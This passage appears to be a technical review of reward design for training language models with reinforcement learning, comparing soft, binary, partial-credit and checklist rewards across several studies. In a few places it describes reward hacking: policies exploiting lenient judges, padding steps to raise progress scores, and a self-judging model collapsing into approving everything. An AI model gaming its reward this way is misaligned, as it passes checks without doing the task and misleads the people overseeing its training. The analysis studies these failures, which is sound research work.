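The soft reward beat the binary reward by 1.5 to 5.3 points under REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO. Under REINFORCE++, the two tied with the small verifier, and the binary reward was 1.5 points ahead with the large one. Su and colleagues left REINFORCE++ out of the published version, where they claim that soft scoring consistently beats binary scoring. That claim is true only of the algorithms they kept.

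With 6,000 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the choice of questions can't explain gaps of four or five points. Differences between training runs might, and Su and colleagues give only one result per setting. In their separate experiment on the amount of training data, a binary reward from the 7B verifier reached 30.8% under RLOO after only 20,000 questions, higher than either the binary or the soft RLOO run with that verifier in the table. This casts doubt on the soft reward's 1.9-point advantage under RLOO, though the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

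In school mathematics, results with soft and binary rewards differed by at most 0.8 points, and the binary reward was slightly ahead in seven of eight comparisons. We would expect this from the argument about average updates, because Su and colleagues' binary reward is a sampled verdict. Using the probability instead should mainly reduce noise, and there is little noise to reduce in mathematics, where most scores are close to 0 or 1. It is unclear why the soft reward didn't help REINFORCE++ on the multi-subject questions, where answers are harder to compare.

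Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the test, which probably inflates the scores of all the policies trained with either verifier. If the 72B model wrongly accepts some kind of answer, a policy that learns to write such answers will also score higher on the test. This is a bigger problem for comparing model verifiers with rules than for comparing soft and binary rewards from the same verifier.

The published version also includes RLOO runs with other policies. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, soft rewards beat binary ones on the multi-subject questions by 0.8 points with the small verifier and 3.5 with the large one. In mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 49.3% with rule-based rewards and almost the same with either type of reward from the large verifier. With the small verifier, it scored only 23.1% with binary rewards and 40.6% with soft ones. Su and colleagues had trained the small verifier on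 answers written by a Qwen model, so it may have misjudged answers in a different model's style. If so, soft rewards reduced the harm from those errors but didn't prevent it.

A soft reward can also fail badly. When Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the verifier without training it for the task, the policy's multi-subject score fell to 10.9% under REINFORCE and 0.3% under RLOO, but reached 27.1% under GRPO. They suggest that small models give correct answers very low probabilities even when their verdicts are right. If every score were too low by the same amount, the error would cancel out when the trainer subtracts the average, so the scores were probably noisy as well as low. If the verdicts were better than the probabilities, a binary reward should have worked, but Su and colleagues published no binary run with this verifier on these questions.

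### Soft rewards that measure the wrong thing

The first version of the paper also has a soft reward that needs no model. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of words that the answer and the reference share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. This did far worse than a binary rule that checks whether the reference appears in the answer:

| Algorithm | Many subjects, binary rule | Many subjects, word overlap | Mathematics, binary rule | Mathematics, word overlap |
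|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 20.3 | 57.2 | 41.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.0 | 21.4 | 56.5 | 46.2 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 16.6 | 58.5 | 44.6 |

In mathematics, the REINFORCE run with word overlap as the reward ended below the untrained policy's 43.4%. Su and colleagues attribute this to the kind of penalty that word overlap puts on extra words. For example, if the reference is "18 metres", the correct answer "The length is therefore 18 metres" shares two of six words and scores 0.33, the same score as the wrong answer "16 metres", which shares one of three.

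In *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, Sahoo (2025) hand-built a more elaborate soft reward that combines the numerical closeness of the answer, the predictability of the text, signs of step-by-step reasoning, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. One of its terms gives 0.95 to an answer of 17 when the right answer is 18. Sahoo trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school word problems for 200 steps under each of four setups: this soft reward, a binary reward plus a small bonus for format, and two schedules that moved gradually from one reward to the other. Accuracy was 40% with the binary reward, 28% with the soft reward, and 33% with each mixed schedule.

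With one run per reward and 100 test questions, the 12-point gap is less than two standard errors. The direction is still plausible, because Sahoo observed that the policy quickly improved on easy parts of the soft reward, such as predictability, but struggled to become more accurate.

Neither word overlap nor Sahoo's reward estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Their poor results are a reason to distrust substitutes for correctness, but they provide little evidence about whether a good verifier's confidence works as a reward.

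### Adding soft scores to a rule-based check

Tao and colleagues tested whether adding soft scores to a binary reward helps. Their method, HERO, uses a reward model to rank answers within bounds set by a rule-based check. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, on worked examples before training them with HERO. Each training set had 2,000 mathematics problems, with answers that were easy to check by rule, answers that were hard to check, or an even mixture of the two. They compared HERO with training on the rule-based check alone and on the reward model alone.

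In each cell below, the first number is the average score on four tests with answers that are easy to check. The second is the average on two tests with answers that are hard to check, which a GPT model graded.

| Policy | Training problems | Rules only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
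| Qwen3-4B | Mixed | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Easy to check | 37.6 / 30.3 | 38.1 / 28.7 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Hard to check | 34.6 / 27.8 | 35.4 / 30.9 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Mixed | 35.4 / 28.2 | 35.6 / 30.1 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO had the best average in all 12 comparisons, by 1.7 to 9.2 points. Each of the two single rewards beat the other in six. The rule-based reward did especially badly when Qwen3-4B was trained on problems with hard-to-check answers. The model then scored 47.4 on the easy-to-check tests, slightly below its 48.2 before reinforcement learning.

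Tao and colleagues describe the 47.4 in their text as an average on hard-to-check tests, but their table gives 54.2. For Qwen3-4B with the reward model alone, the scores on all four easy-to-check tests after hard training match those after mixed training to one decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

HERO scored 73.2 on HardVerify-Math, one of the hard-to-check tests, compared with 61.0 for rules alone. The test has 250 problems and is scored on one answer to each, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The 12.2-point gap is large even with that error. It is less certain that giving extra weight to some problems helps. Removing the weights lowered HERO's score on this test to 69.4 and its average on the easy-to-check tests from 62.0 to 60.8. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times larger changed the two scores to 71.4 and 62.8, so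 a stronger source of soft scores made no clear difference.

HERO adds both a second verifier and a graded reward, so comparing it with rules alone cannot separate their effects. To do that, Tao and colleagues would need a run in which the reward model gives each answer a small fixed bonus or penalty instead of a graded one. When the rules reject many correct answers, a second verifier might help whether its reward is fixed or graded.

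### A calibrated judge against the answer key

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a soft reward could replace the answer key. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Dr. GRPO for 100 steps on problems from MATH and changed only the reward. One reward was the score from their calibrated decision head, which did not see the reference answers. The others were a binary reward from the answer key, a soft reward from the ordinary judge (the head's base model, read through its option letters), and a coin flip for every answer. The coin flip is an important control because Qwen models have improved in some experiments even with random rewards.

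| Reward | MATH500 | MATH500, solved in any of four attempts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 85.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Random | 72.8% | 85.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Ordinary judge, soft | 75.5% | 88.4% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Decision head, soft | 76.8% | 88.4% | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Answer key, binary | 76.9% | 89.2% | 14.4% | 13.1% |

On MATH500, the decision head scored 4.0 points higher than the random reward (95% interval 2.05 to 6.05) and 0.1 points lower than the answer key (interval from 1.75 points lower to 1.50 higher). This is good evidence that a reward without reference answers can produce most of the improvement that an answer key does on these problems, though it doesn't rule out a modest loss.

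The two successful runs also changed the policy in similar ways. Average MATH500 answers grew from 837 tokens to 1,056 with the decision head and 1,049 with the answer key, while the other two policies stayed near 860. With the head, the policy solved 31 problems that it had failed in all four attempts before training, and lost 15. With the answer key, it gained 32 and lost 12. It seems unlikely that the answers grew longer because the policy was exploiting its judge, since training with the answer key lengthened them almost as much.

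The results don't show which of the two judges trains a better policy. The decision head led by 1.3 points, but the interval, from −0.5 to 3.1, includes zero. Halfway through training, the ordinary judge was ahead, 74.8% to 73.9%. When Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated the head's halfway checkpoint again, it scored 74.85%, so the test itself is noisy by about a point. The decision head ranks answers better, but that could help in only 43% of the groups, because in the rest all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong.

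Each reward was tested in only one training run, so the intervals leave out variation between runs. The judge was also about 15 times larger than the policy, which makes its task easier than it would be when a developer trains a model near the limit of what any judge can check. When training used only problems that the policy mostly failed, the decision head did somewhat worse than the answer key.

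None of these runs used a thresholded version of the head's own score. Soft scores may have tied with the answer key because they limit the harm from the judge's mistakes, or because the judge makes too few mistakes on MATH to matter. If the second explanation is right, rounding the judge's scores would have worked just as well.

### Four forms of the same score

A pilot in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* compared using a score directly as the reward with using the same score thresholded to pass or fail. The score was the probability that a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned to having written the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 374 GRPO updates with each form of reward, once on grade-school mathematics and once on programming. They tested each trained model twice on about 300 problems and kept the better result. The table gives the gains in percentage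 points.

| Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
| Logit | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| Probability | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |

The standard error of each average is 1.8 to 2.0 points, so the plain probability's lead of 1.7 points over the threshold could easily be chance. The threshold was also ahead in programming. The logarithm's lead of 6.0 points is less likely to be chance, although there was only one run for each task.

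The threshold of 0.5 was probably too high for mathematics. Before training, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own mathematics answers an average score of only 0.43, so the threshold would reject many answers of the kind the reward was meant to encourage. A lower threshold might have done better. The risk of choosing a poor threshold is a real disadvantage when a trainer doesn't know the scale of the scores, but this result doesn't show that a well-chosen one would do worse.

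*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) made the same change to the reward in safety training. The amount of harmful text that the judge confidently passed as safe fell in all 11 runs that used its probability as the reward, but rose in both runs that thresholded the probability at 0.5.

### How much repeated runs differ

The main experiments in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* also compare soft and binary rewards, with three runs per setting. The soft reward is the logarithm of DeepSeek V4 Flash's probability that the answer is correct, judged without a reference. The binary reward comes from checking the answer against an answer key or running the policy's code. Each run went through 1,000 questions twice, with four answers per question each time. The scores are average percentages of correct answers.

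| Task | Before training | Soft, no reference | Binary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 57.9 | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 55.7 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Programming | 38.8 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| Database queries | 47.9 | 40.6 | 59.0 |

The binary reward did better in mathematics, where its worst run beat the soft reward's best run. The soft reward did better on common-sense questions, possibly because of a side effect of the binary reward. In two of the three binary-reward runs, the policy stopped writing explanations and gave answers of only four tokens, although one of those runs later recovered.

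The poor average for database queries comes from a single run that scored 0%. In that run, the policy began surrounding its queries with prose, which the test program rejects but the judge didn't penalise. The other two soft-reward runs scored 60.3% and 61.5%, within the 56.6% to 63.5% range of the binary-check runs. An exact check enforces the required format automatically, but a trainer who uses a judge may need to add a format check.

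In programming, three repeated runs with the same binary reward scored 43.2%, 47.5% and 50.4%, so a single pair of runs could differ by several points even if the two rewards were equally good. The variation was much smaller in mathematics, where the binary check had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and larger training sets may reduce it further. Still, a gap of one or two points between single runs in the other experiments is weak evidence that one reward is better, and somewhat larger gaps perhaps call for caution too.

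### What soft rewards have not shown

Some of the evidence given for soft rewards is about model verifiers instead. In the published version of their paper, Su and colleagues argue that soft rewards scale better, but their scaling results are the binary-reward numbers from the first version, with no soft-reward run added.

The two versions also differ in how they describe the results on two other collections of questions, NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct. The first version gives 39.8% and 44.0% for RLOO with binary rewards from the 7B verifier. The published version gives the same figures but calls the rewards soft, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong. In any case, the comparison is with a rule-based reward, so it can't separate the effect of the reward's form from the effect of the verifier's quality.

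### What model developers use

StepFun's report on its model Step 3.5 Flash (2026) says the company uses confidence scores as rewards for tasks that depend on preferences. Elsewhere, it maps a middle grade to a binary reward to give the policy a clearer signal. This is reasonable if a middle grade reflects a vague judgement more than an estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

Other large developers have moved toward judges that write out their reasoning. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek-V4 uses a judge that follows a written list of criteria in place of reward models that output one number, and that the policy itself acts as this judge. They also report that Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, uses a judge that writes its own criteria and ranks the candidate answers in a tournament of one-to-one comparisons. A ranking can support a graded reward even though no single comparison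 has a confidence score. Neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated. The report on the earlier Kimi K2 lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.

These choices show that developers are willing to use model judges on tasks without an exact check. They aren't evidence for or against soft rewards, because the developers' systems differ in many other ways.

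### Choosing a reward on this evidence

For mathematics problems with short answers and a reliable answer key, a binary reward is the better default. When a verifier sees the reference answer, its probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they add almost nothing to a pass-or-fail verdict. In the one comparison with repeated runs, the exact check also beat a soft judge that did not see the reference. If a rule-based check rejects many correct answers, HERO's results suggest keeping it and adding a small soft score within fixed bounds.

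The case for a soft reward is strongest when the verifier has to compare varied, free-form answers with a reference. Many of its scores may then fall near the middle of the range, and using them directly avoids the noise of sampling a pass-or-fail verdict. This probably helps some algorithms, but how much is uncertain. A soft reward also makes sense when there is no answer key and the judge is much stronger than the policy, although thresholding the same judge's scores might work as well.

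None of these studies compared training a reasoning policy on a calibrated probability of correctness with training it on the same probability converted to pass or fail by a well-chosen threshold. None compared raw and calibrated scores as training rewards either, so it is unknown how much of the benefit of calibration on fixed data carries over to the policy. Both experiments are easy to set up, since they need only one verifier and a change to the reward formula.

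The main cost is repetition. If runs with the same reward have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the averages of n runs each has a standard error of

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

In Su and colleagues' multi-subject experiment, seven of the eight gaps between soft and binary rewards were smaller than 4 points, and each came from a single pair of runs. A true gap of 2 points would equal two standard errors only with eight runs for each reward.

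## Giving credit when every sampled answer is wrong

If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time and writes eight answers, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A binary reward gives each of them 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Some trainers therefore give failed answers credit for partial progress. The policy can then learn from these groups, but this also rewards wrong answers.

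### How many groups fail completely

With a success rate of p and G answers per group, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G:

| Success rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups work well when the policy's success rate on a problem is 10%, but at 1% they require a lot of compute, and they don't help if the policy never solves the problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* applies this arithmetic to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. In groups of eight answers, 44% of the groups would be entirely correct or entirely incorrect. With 64 answers per group, the share would still be 17%.

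DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer is wrong and samples others in their place. In that paper's simulated training run, this was the fastest method but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. The policy also learns nothing from a problem while every attempt at it fails.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training and found that relative performance was lower when more problems had no correct sampled answers (a correlation of −0.86). A weaker policy also fails more often, so this correlation doesn't prove that the missing training signal lowered performance.

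The problem is much worse when an answer has to meet many requirements at once. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about heart problems. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, one at a time. Over 1,000 training steps, the model wrote 6,000 answers in groups of six. Only 21 answers met every positive criterion and broke none of the negative ones. At least 979 of the 1,000 groups would therefore have provided no learning signal under a binary reward, even though some of the failed answers scored about 0.9. A graded reward was above zero for 62% of the answers. The researchers calculated the binary rewards afterward and didn't train a model on them, but such a model would probably have learned little.

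### Measuring how far a solution got

In a mathematical solution, a natural measure of partial success is how much of the work comes before the first mistake. Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision head can estimate this, because one of its questions asks which step contains the earliest error. If q(k) is the probability it gives to step k of n, and q(none) is the probability that there is no error, Agnihotri and Kapoor define progress as

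$$\text{prog} = q(\text{none}) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} q(k)\,\frac{k-1}{n}$$

This is the expected share of steps that come before the first error. Suppose that a trace has ten steps, and that the head gives a probability of 0.2 to step 4, 0.5 to step 7, 0.2 to step 9 and 0.1 to no error. Then

$$\text{prog} = 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.62$$

The score mixes how likely an error is with how early it occurs. A head that assigns 100% probability to a first error at step 7 gives 0.60, and so does one that assigns 60% to no error and 40% to an error at the first step.

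Agnihotri and Kapoor turned progress into two rewards. The hybrid reward gives 1 to an answer that matches the answer key and half of its progress score to any other, so the trace above would earn 0.31. The other reward doesn't use the key. If r is the head's confidence that the final answer is correct, it is

$$R = r + (1 - r) \times 0.5 \times \text{prog}$$

With r = 0.1, the same trace would earn 0.38.

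If the other seven answers in its group also fail, with progress scores of 0.3, the hybrid reward gives this trace an advantage of +0.14 and each of the others −0.02. A binary reward would give the only correct answer in a group of eight +0.875, so the push toward a promising failure is fairly gentle. It stays gentle only because Agnihotri and Kapoor use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. With that division, the best failure would get as large an advantage as a lone success, as in the gradient leak.

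The progress score also depends on how the policy divides its work into steps. A trace with its first error at step 7 of 10 scores 0.6. Adding ten trivial but correct steps at the start would move the error to step 17 of 20 and raise the score to 0.8. Such padding doesn't seem to have occurred in Agnihotri and Kapoor's hybrid run, where longer failed answers tended to earn less partial credit, but the run lasted only 50 training steps.

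### Checking that the flagged step is a real error

This helps only if the head correctly identifies the earliest error. The single question about the earliest error scored 76.4 on the human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench without any calibration labels, compared with 72.2 for a process reward model trained for the task.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested the head on their own policy's answers, which had no human labels. They took 800 failed answers and had the policy finish each one eight more times, four from just before the flagged step and four from just after it. If the step is a mistake, the policy should succeed less often when the step is kept.

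| Step chosen by | Success from before the step | Success from after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Decision head | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary judge | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Random choice | 9.1% | 9.7% |

Including the step that the head flagged roughly halved the success rate, while including a random step made no real difference. This is good evidence that the head finds real errors. It is weaker evidence that progress should be rewarded, because many sound beginnings on hard problems do not lead to a right answer. Even solutions cut off before the flagged mistake led to one only 13.3% of the time.

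### Training on problems the policy mostly fails

Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run used the whole MATH training set, where their reference-free reward roughly matched the answer key. For a harder test, they kept only the 1,758 problems that the policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The policy had failed all eight attempts on 823 problems in the full set. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the hard problems for 50 steps with each of three rewards. The last column shows accuracy on the training problems over the final ten steps.

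| Reward | MATH500, step 25 | MATH500, step 50 | Hardest level, step 50 | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 72.2% | 44.8% | – |
| Answer key | 75.0% | 75.3% | 50.6% | 23.0% |
| Decision head, no key | 72.3% | 74.1% | 48.9% | 19.6% |
| Answer key plus step credit | 71.9% | 75.7% | 52.1% | 21.6% |

The policy trained without the answer key improved by 1.9 points on MATH500 (95% interval 0.2 to 3.8). Compared with the policy trained on the key alone, it scored 1.2 points lower, and the policy trained with step credit scored 0.4 points higher. Neither difference is statistically significant, and each reward had only one run. On the two AIME sets combined, only the policy trained with step credit improved significantly over the untrained policy, but its lead over the policy trained on the key alone could easily be chance.

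The halfway results count against the idea that partial credit speeds up learning. By step 25, the run using only the answer key had made nearly all of its gain, while the run with step credit was still at the level of the untrained policy. This happened even though 42% to 51% of the step-credit run's groups had no correct answer and would have provided no signal under the answer key alone. Partial credit may weaken the signal in groups that do contain a correct answer. If one answer is correct and the other seven earn 0.25 each, the correct one has an advantage of +0.66, instead of the +0.875 it would have if the others earned nothing.

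Step credit also slowed training. A training step took about 4 minutes with the key alone, 8 with step credit added and 13.5 with the head alone. In 8 minutes, a trainer could probably sample 16 answers to each problem instead of eight and check them against the key. At a 10% success rate, that would cut the share of all-wrong groups from 43% to 19% without rewarding any wrong answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor didn't test this alternative, which seems to me the most important one for step credit to beat.

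### Why the reward without the key fell short

Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the head's overconfidence. On the hard problems, its average confidence in the final answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. They had fitted the correction to its scores on a set where 36% of answers were correct, and the corrected scores are too high when correct answers are rarer. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with the answer key, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

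Overconfidence explains only part of that. Failed answers had an average progress score of about 0.51 before training, so the formula would give them a reward of about 0.26 even if the head assigned them zero probability of being correct. Much of the 0.41 is therefore intended partial credit.

The researchers suggest refitting the correction on about a hundred labelled hard answers. That should fix the calibration, but it might not widen the margin between the scores of correct and wrong answers. If only the mix of correct and wrong answers has changed, the right correction lowers the log-odds of every score by about 1.0. A correct answer scored 0.6 would drop to 0.35 and a wrong one scored 0.2 would drop to 0.08, shrinking the margin from 0.40 to 0.27. A small margin mostly slows learning, and accuracy on the training problems was still rising when the run ended, so a longer run or a higher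 learning rate might help more than refitting.

Other evidence for grading failed solutions is also mixed. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) used a judge of individual steps to distinguish between answers in groups where every answer was wrong, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Average performance across nine benchmarks improved, mainly in the early and middle parts of training, but some benchmarks did not improve.

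### Learning from failed groups without paying for them

A trainer can also use a signal other than the reward. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores up to three of the policy's past successes for each problem. When every new attempt fails, it gives a copy of the policy a stored solution and trains the policy to match that copy's predictions for each token. On science and tool-use questions, the full method averaged 79.5%, compared with 74.9% without the store. The store can't help with a problem that the policy has never solved.

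*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives the teaching copy information about what went wrong in the failed attempts. In one of its examples, four of eight attempts ran out of space without running code, a fifth was cut off after one failed call, and three ran code built on a wrong idea. All eight get the same binary reward. Partial credit would probably give the three that ran code a higher score, but a description of the failures can help the policy avoid both mistakes.

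### Checklists: less noise, but pay for incomplete answers

Many requests have no sequence of steps to grade but do have separate requirements. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cohere, turns each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions and rewards the share that a judge answers with yes. For example, an answer that covers the right topic in the right number of bullet points but uses a forbidden word meets two of three requirements and earns 0.67.

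Averaging the judge's verdicts over a checklist makes the reward less noisy. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the reward for K items is at most 1/(4K), or 0.025 for ten items, while a single verdict can have a variance of up to 0.25. The benefit is smaller if errors tend to occur together. Averaging also gives an incomplete answer some reward, however long the checklist is.

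Dash and colleagues work out when the trade is worthwhile, taking a strict pass or fail as the true reward. For a complete answer, it is enough that the judge recognises a met requirement at least as reliably as it recognises a complete answer. For a failed answer, the true reward is 0. A judge that gives one verdict and rejects a share Q of failures wrongly pays 1 with probability 1 − Q, so its expected squared error is 1 − Q. For the checklist, let f be the share of requirements that the answer meets, a the judge's sensitivity (the share of met items it accepts) and b its specificity (the share of unmet items it rejects). The average reward is

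$$m = f a + (1 - f)(1 - b)$$

and the checklist is at least as accurate as the single verdict if

$$m^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - Q$$

With ten items and a and b both 0.9, an answer that meets half of the items has m = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and the left side is 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275. The condition then holds only if the single-verdict judge rejects at most 72.5% of failures. For an answer that meets nine of the ten, m is 0.82 and the left side is about 0.70, so the judge would have to reject at most about 30% of failures, and few trainers would use a judge that inaccurate. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though using the exact variance raises the two limits only to about 74% and 32%.

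A checklist is therefore usually the less accurate reward for near misses. But this analysis looks at one answer at a time and counts all partial credit as error. The ideal update by its standard is no update when every answer in a group fails. The analysis can show whether a checklist estimates strict success more accurately, but not whether partial credit helps a policy that never succeeds.

### What the checklists achieved

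Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on requests whose requirements a program could check. To produce the reward, one of two language models judged answers against checklists written by DeepSeek-R1, which usually had five to eight items. The researchers used the program's checks only for evaluation and for a comparison run. The table shows scores on IFEval, the benchmark for following precise instructions.

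| Reward | 20-billion-parameter judge | 120-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| Single verdict | 80.8% | 85.6% |

The untrained policy scored 73.9%, and training on the program's own checks raised the score to 88.9%. Learned judges therefore produced most of the possible gain. The checklist helped with the weaker judge but made no clear difference with the stronger one, which fits the theory if the stronger judge's single verdicts are less noisy. With 541 test requests, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even the 3.4-point gap is only moderately strong evidence.

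The comparison also changes two things at once, because a checklist gives the judge easier questions and the policy partial credit. Giving a reward of 1 only to answers that pass every item on the same checklist would show which change matters.

Checklist quality also mattered. After 200 steps with the smaller judge, DeepSeek-R1's checklists gave 82.4%, while checklists written by the untrained policy gave 75.1%. Poor checklists left out requirements, combined several into one item, or added irrelevant ones, such as whether the answer was engaging.

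How a trainer combines the criteria may also matter. In the heart study, a plain weighted average raised accuracy only from 36.2% to 39.6%, while two other graded rewards raised it to about 50%. One adds a bonus for a perfect answer. The other increases the reward when a question has more criteria, which Ahmadi and colleagues say strengthens the learning signal on complex questions. But this multiplies all six rewards for a question by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor, as it would cancel HERO's weights. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps how the rewards weigh the criteria and penalise harmful content.

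### When the policy judges itself

A trainer can avoid running a separate judge by having the policy check its own answers. When Dash and colleagues did this without safeguards, the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They call this always-yes collapse, because the policy comes to approve nearly every item it judges.

They give two causes. When the policy judges answers, it tends to overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing them. And because both jobs use the same parameters, an update can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient instead of improving the answers. A separate experiment points to the shared updates as the main danger. When a frozen copy of the untrained policy judged the answers for 200 steps, the score stayed at 73.8%, so a poor judge alone did not make the policy worse.

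Dash and colleagues added several safeguards. The model checks each item several times and also trains as a judge on examples with known labels and on recent answers that it judged consistently. A penalty discourages "yes" verdicts on disputed items in answers that failed overall. An answer that passes every item earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns scaled-down partial credit. With three checks per item and a well-chosen penalty, the score reached 75.6% after 100 steps. Adding the recent answers raised it to 76.3%, and using eight checks raised it to 77.0%.

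That gain is small compared with the 84% or 85% from a separate judge, though those runs were five times as long. The safeguards were also tested for only 100 steps, while the unprotected run lasted 400, so we don't yet know whether they would prevent a collapse over a run that long.

### When partial credit changes the goal

Under most of these rewards, a complete answer earns more than an incomplete one. If the policy can learn to give complete answers every time, partial credit affects only how quickly it learns to do so. But when it has to choose between methods that both fail often, partial credit can also change which method earns more reward on average.

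Suppose that a bold method solves a hard problem 30% of the time and otherwise goes wrong almost at once, with a progress score of 0.1. A cautious method solves it only 10% of the time but otherwise gets 80% of the way. If failed answers earn half of their progress score, the average rewards are

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.335 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.46$$

Training would favour the cautious method, even though it solves the problem a third as often as the bold one. The bold method earns more only if failed answers get less than about 31% of their progress score. Partial credit is therefore most likely to mislead training on the hard problems it is meant for. A trainer can reduce the risk by lowering that percentage as successes become more common, or by giving partial credit only in groups without a correct answer. The second option preserves the training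 signal from correct answers, but training would still favour the cautious method in groups where every answer fails.

For a mathematics problem with one right answer, any such change of goal is a loss. For a request with ten separate requirements, an answer that meets nine may be nearly as useful as a complete one, and partial credit can reflect what the user wants better than pass or fail. This depends on which requirement the answer misses. A clinician reviewed 56 answers from the best model in the heart study and noted a missed emergency referral in five. When the score is an average over many criteria, such an omission lowers it only slightly, unless the trainer gives that criterion a large weight or withholds all credit from answers that fail it.

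## How wrong scores damage training, and how to notice

Partial credit rewards wrong answers on purpose, but every verifier also rewards some by mistake. A policy can still improve despite many such mistakes if they are random. A mistake that the policy can learn to cause is much more dangerous, even if it is rare when training starts.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that a binary verifier accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of correct ones, and that nothing else about an answer affects its chance of being misjudged. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

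$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid y] = f + J\,y, \qquad J = 1 - f - m$$

Subtracting the group's average removes f, because every answer gets it. The remaining update is the one the true labels would give, multiplied by J. A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has J = 0.7, so the update points in the right direction on average but is only 70% as large. If a verifier flips a share ε of all its verdicts, J is 1 − 2ε. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) uses this value as a benchmark for how much of the possible gain a noisy reward should keep, which is 80% when one verdict in ten is flipped.

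Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend the argument to a whole training run. They predict that the policy improves if J is positive, does not change if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdicts of the test programs at chosen rates. The untrained policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs.

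| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning matches the prediction. Rad and colleagues also predict that noise slows training without changing where it ends, but this is untested because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. This second prediction also applies only when there is no KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J makes the resulting policy worse.

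At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues' formula for late training predicts the opposite, but these policies were far from that stage. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards probably explains part of the difference. At a 13% success rate, error-free rewards have a standard deviation of 0.33. Accepting 70% of wrong answers raises it to 0.44, which shrinks the advantages, while rejecting 70% of correct answers lowers it to 0.19, which enlarges them. The real difference is smaller than these figures suggest, because rejecting so many correct answers leaves most groups of eight with no reward.

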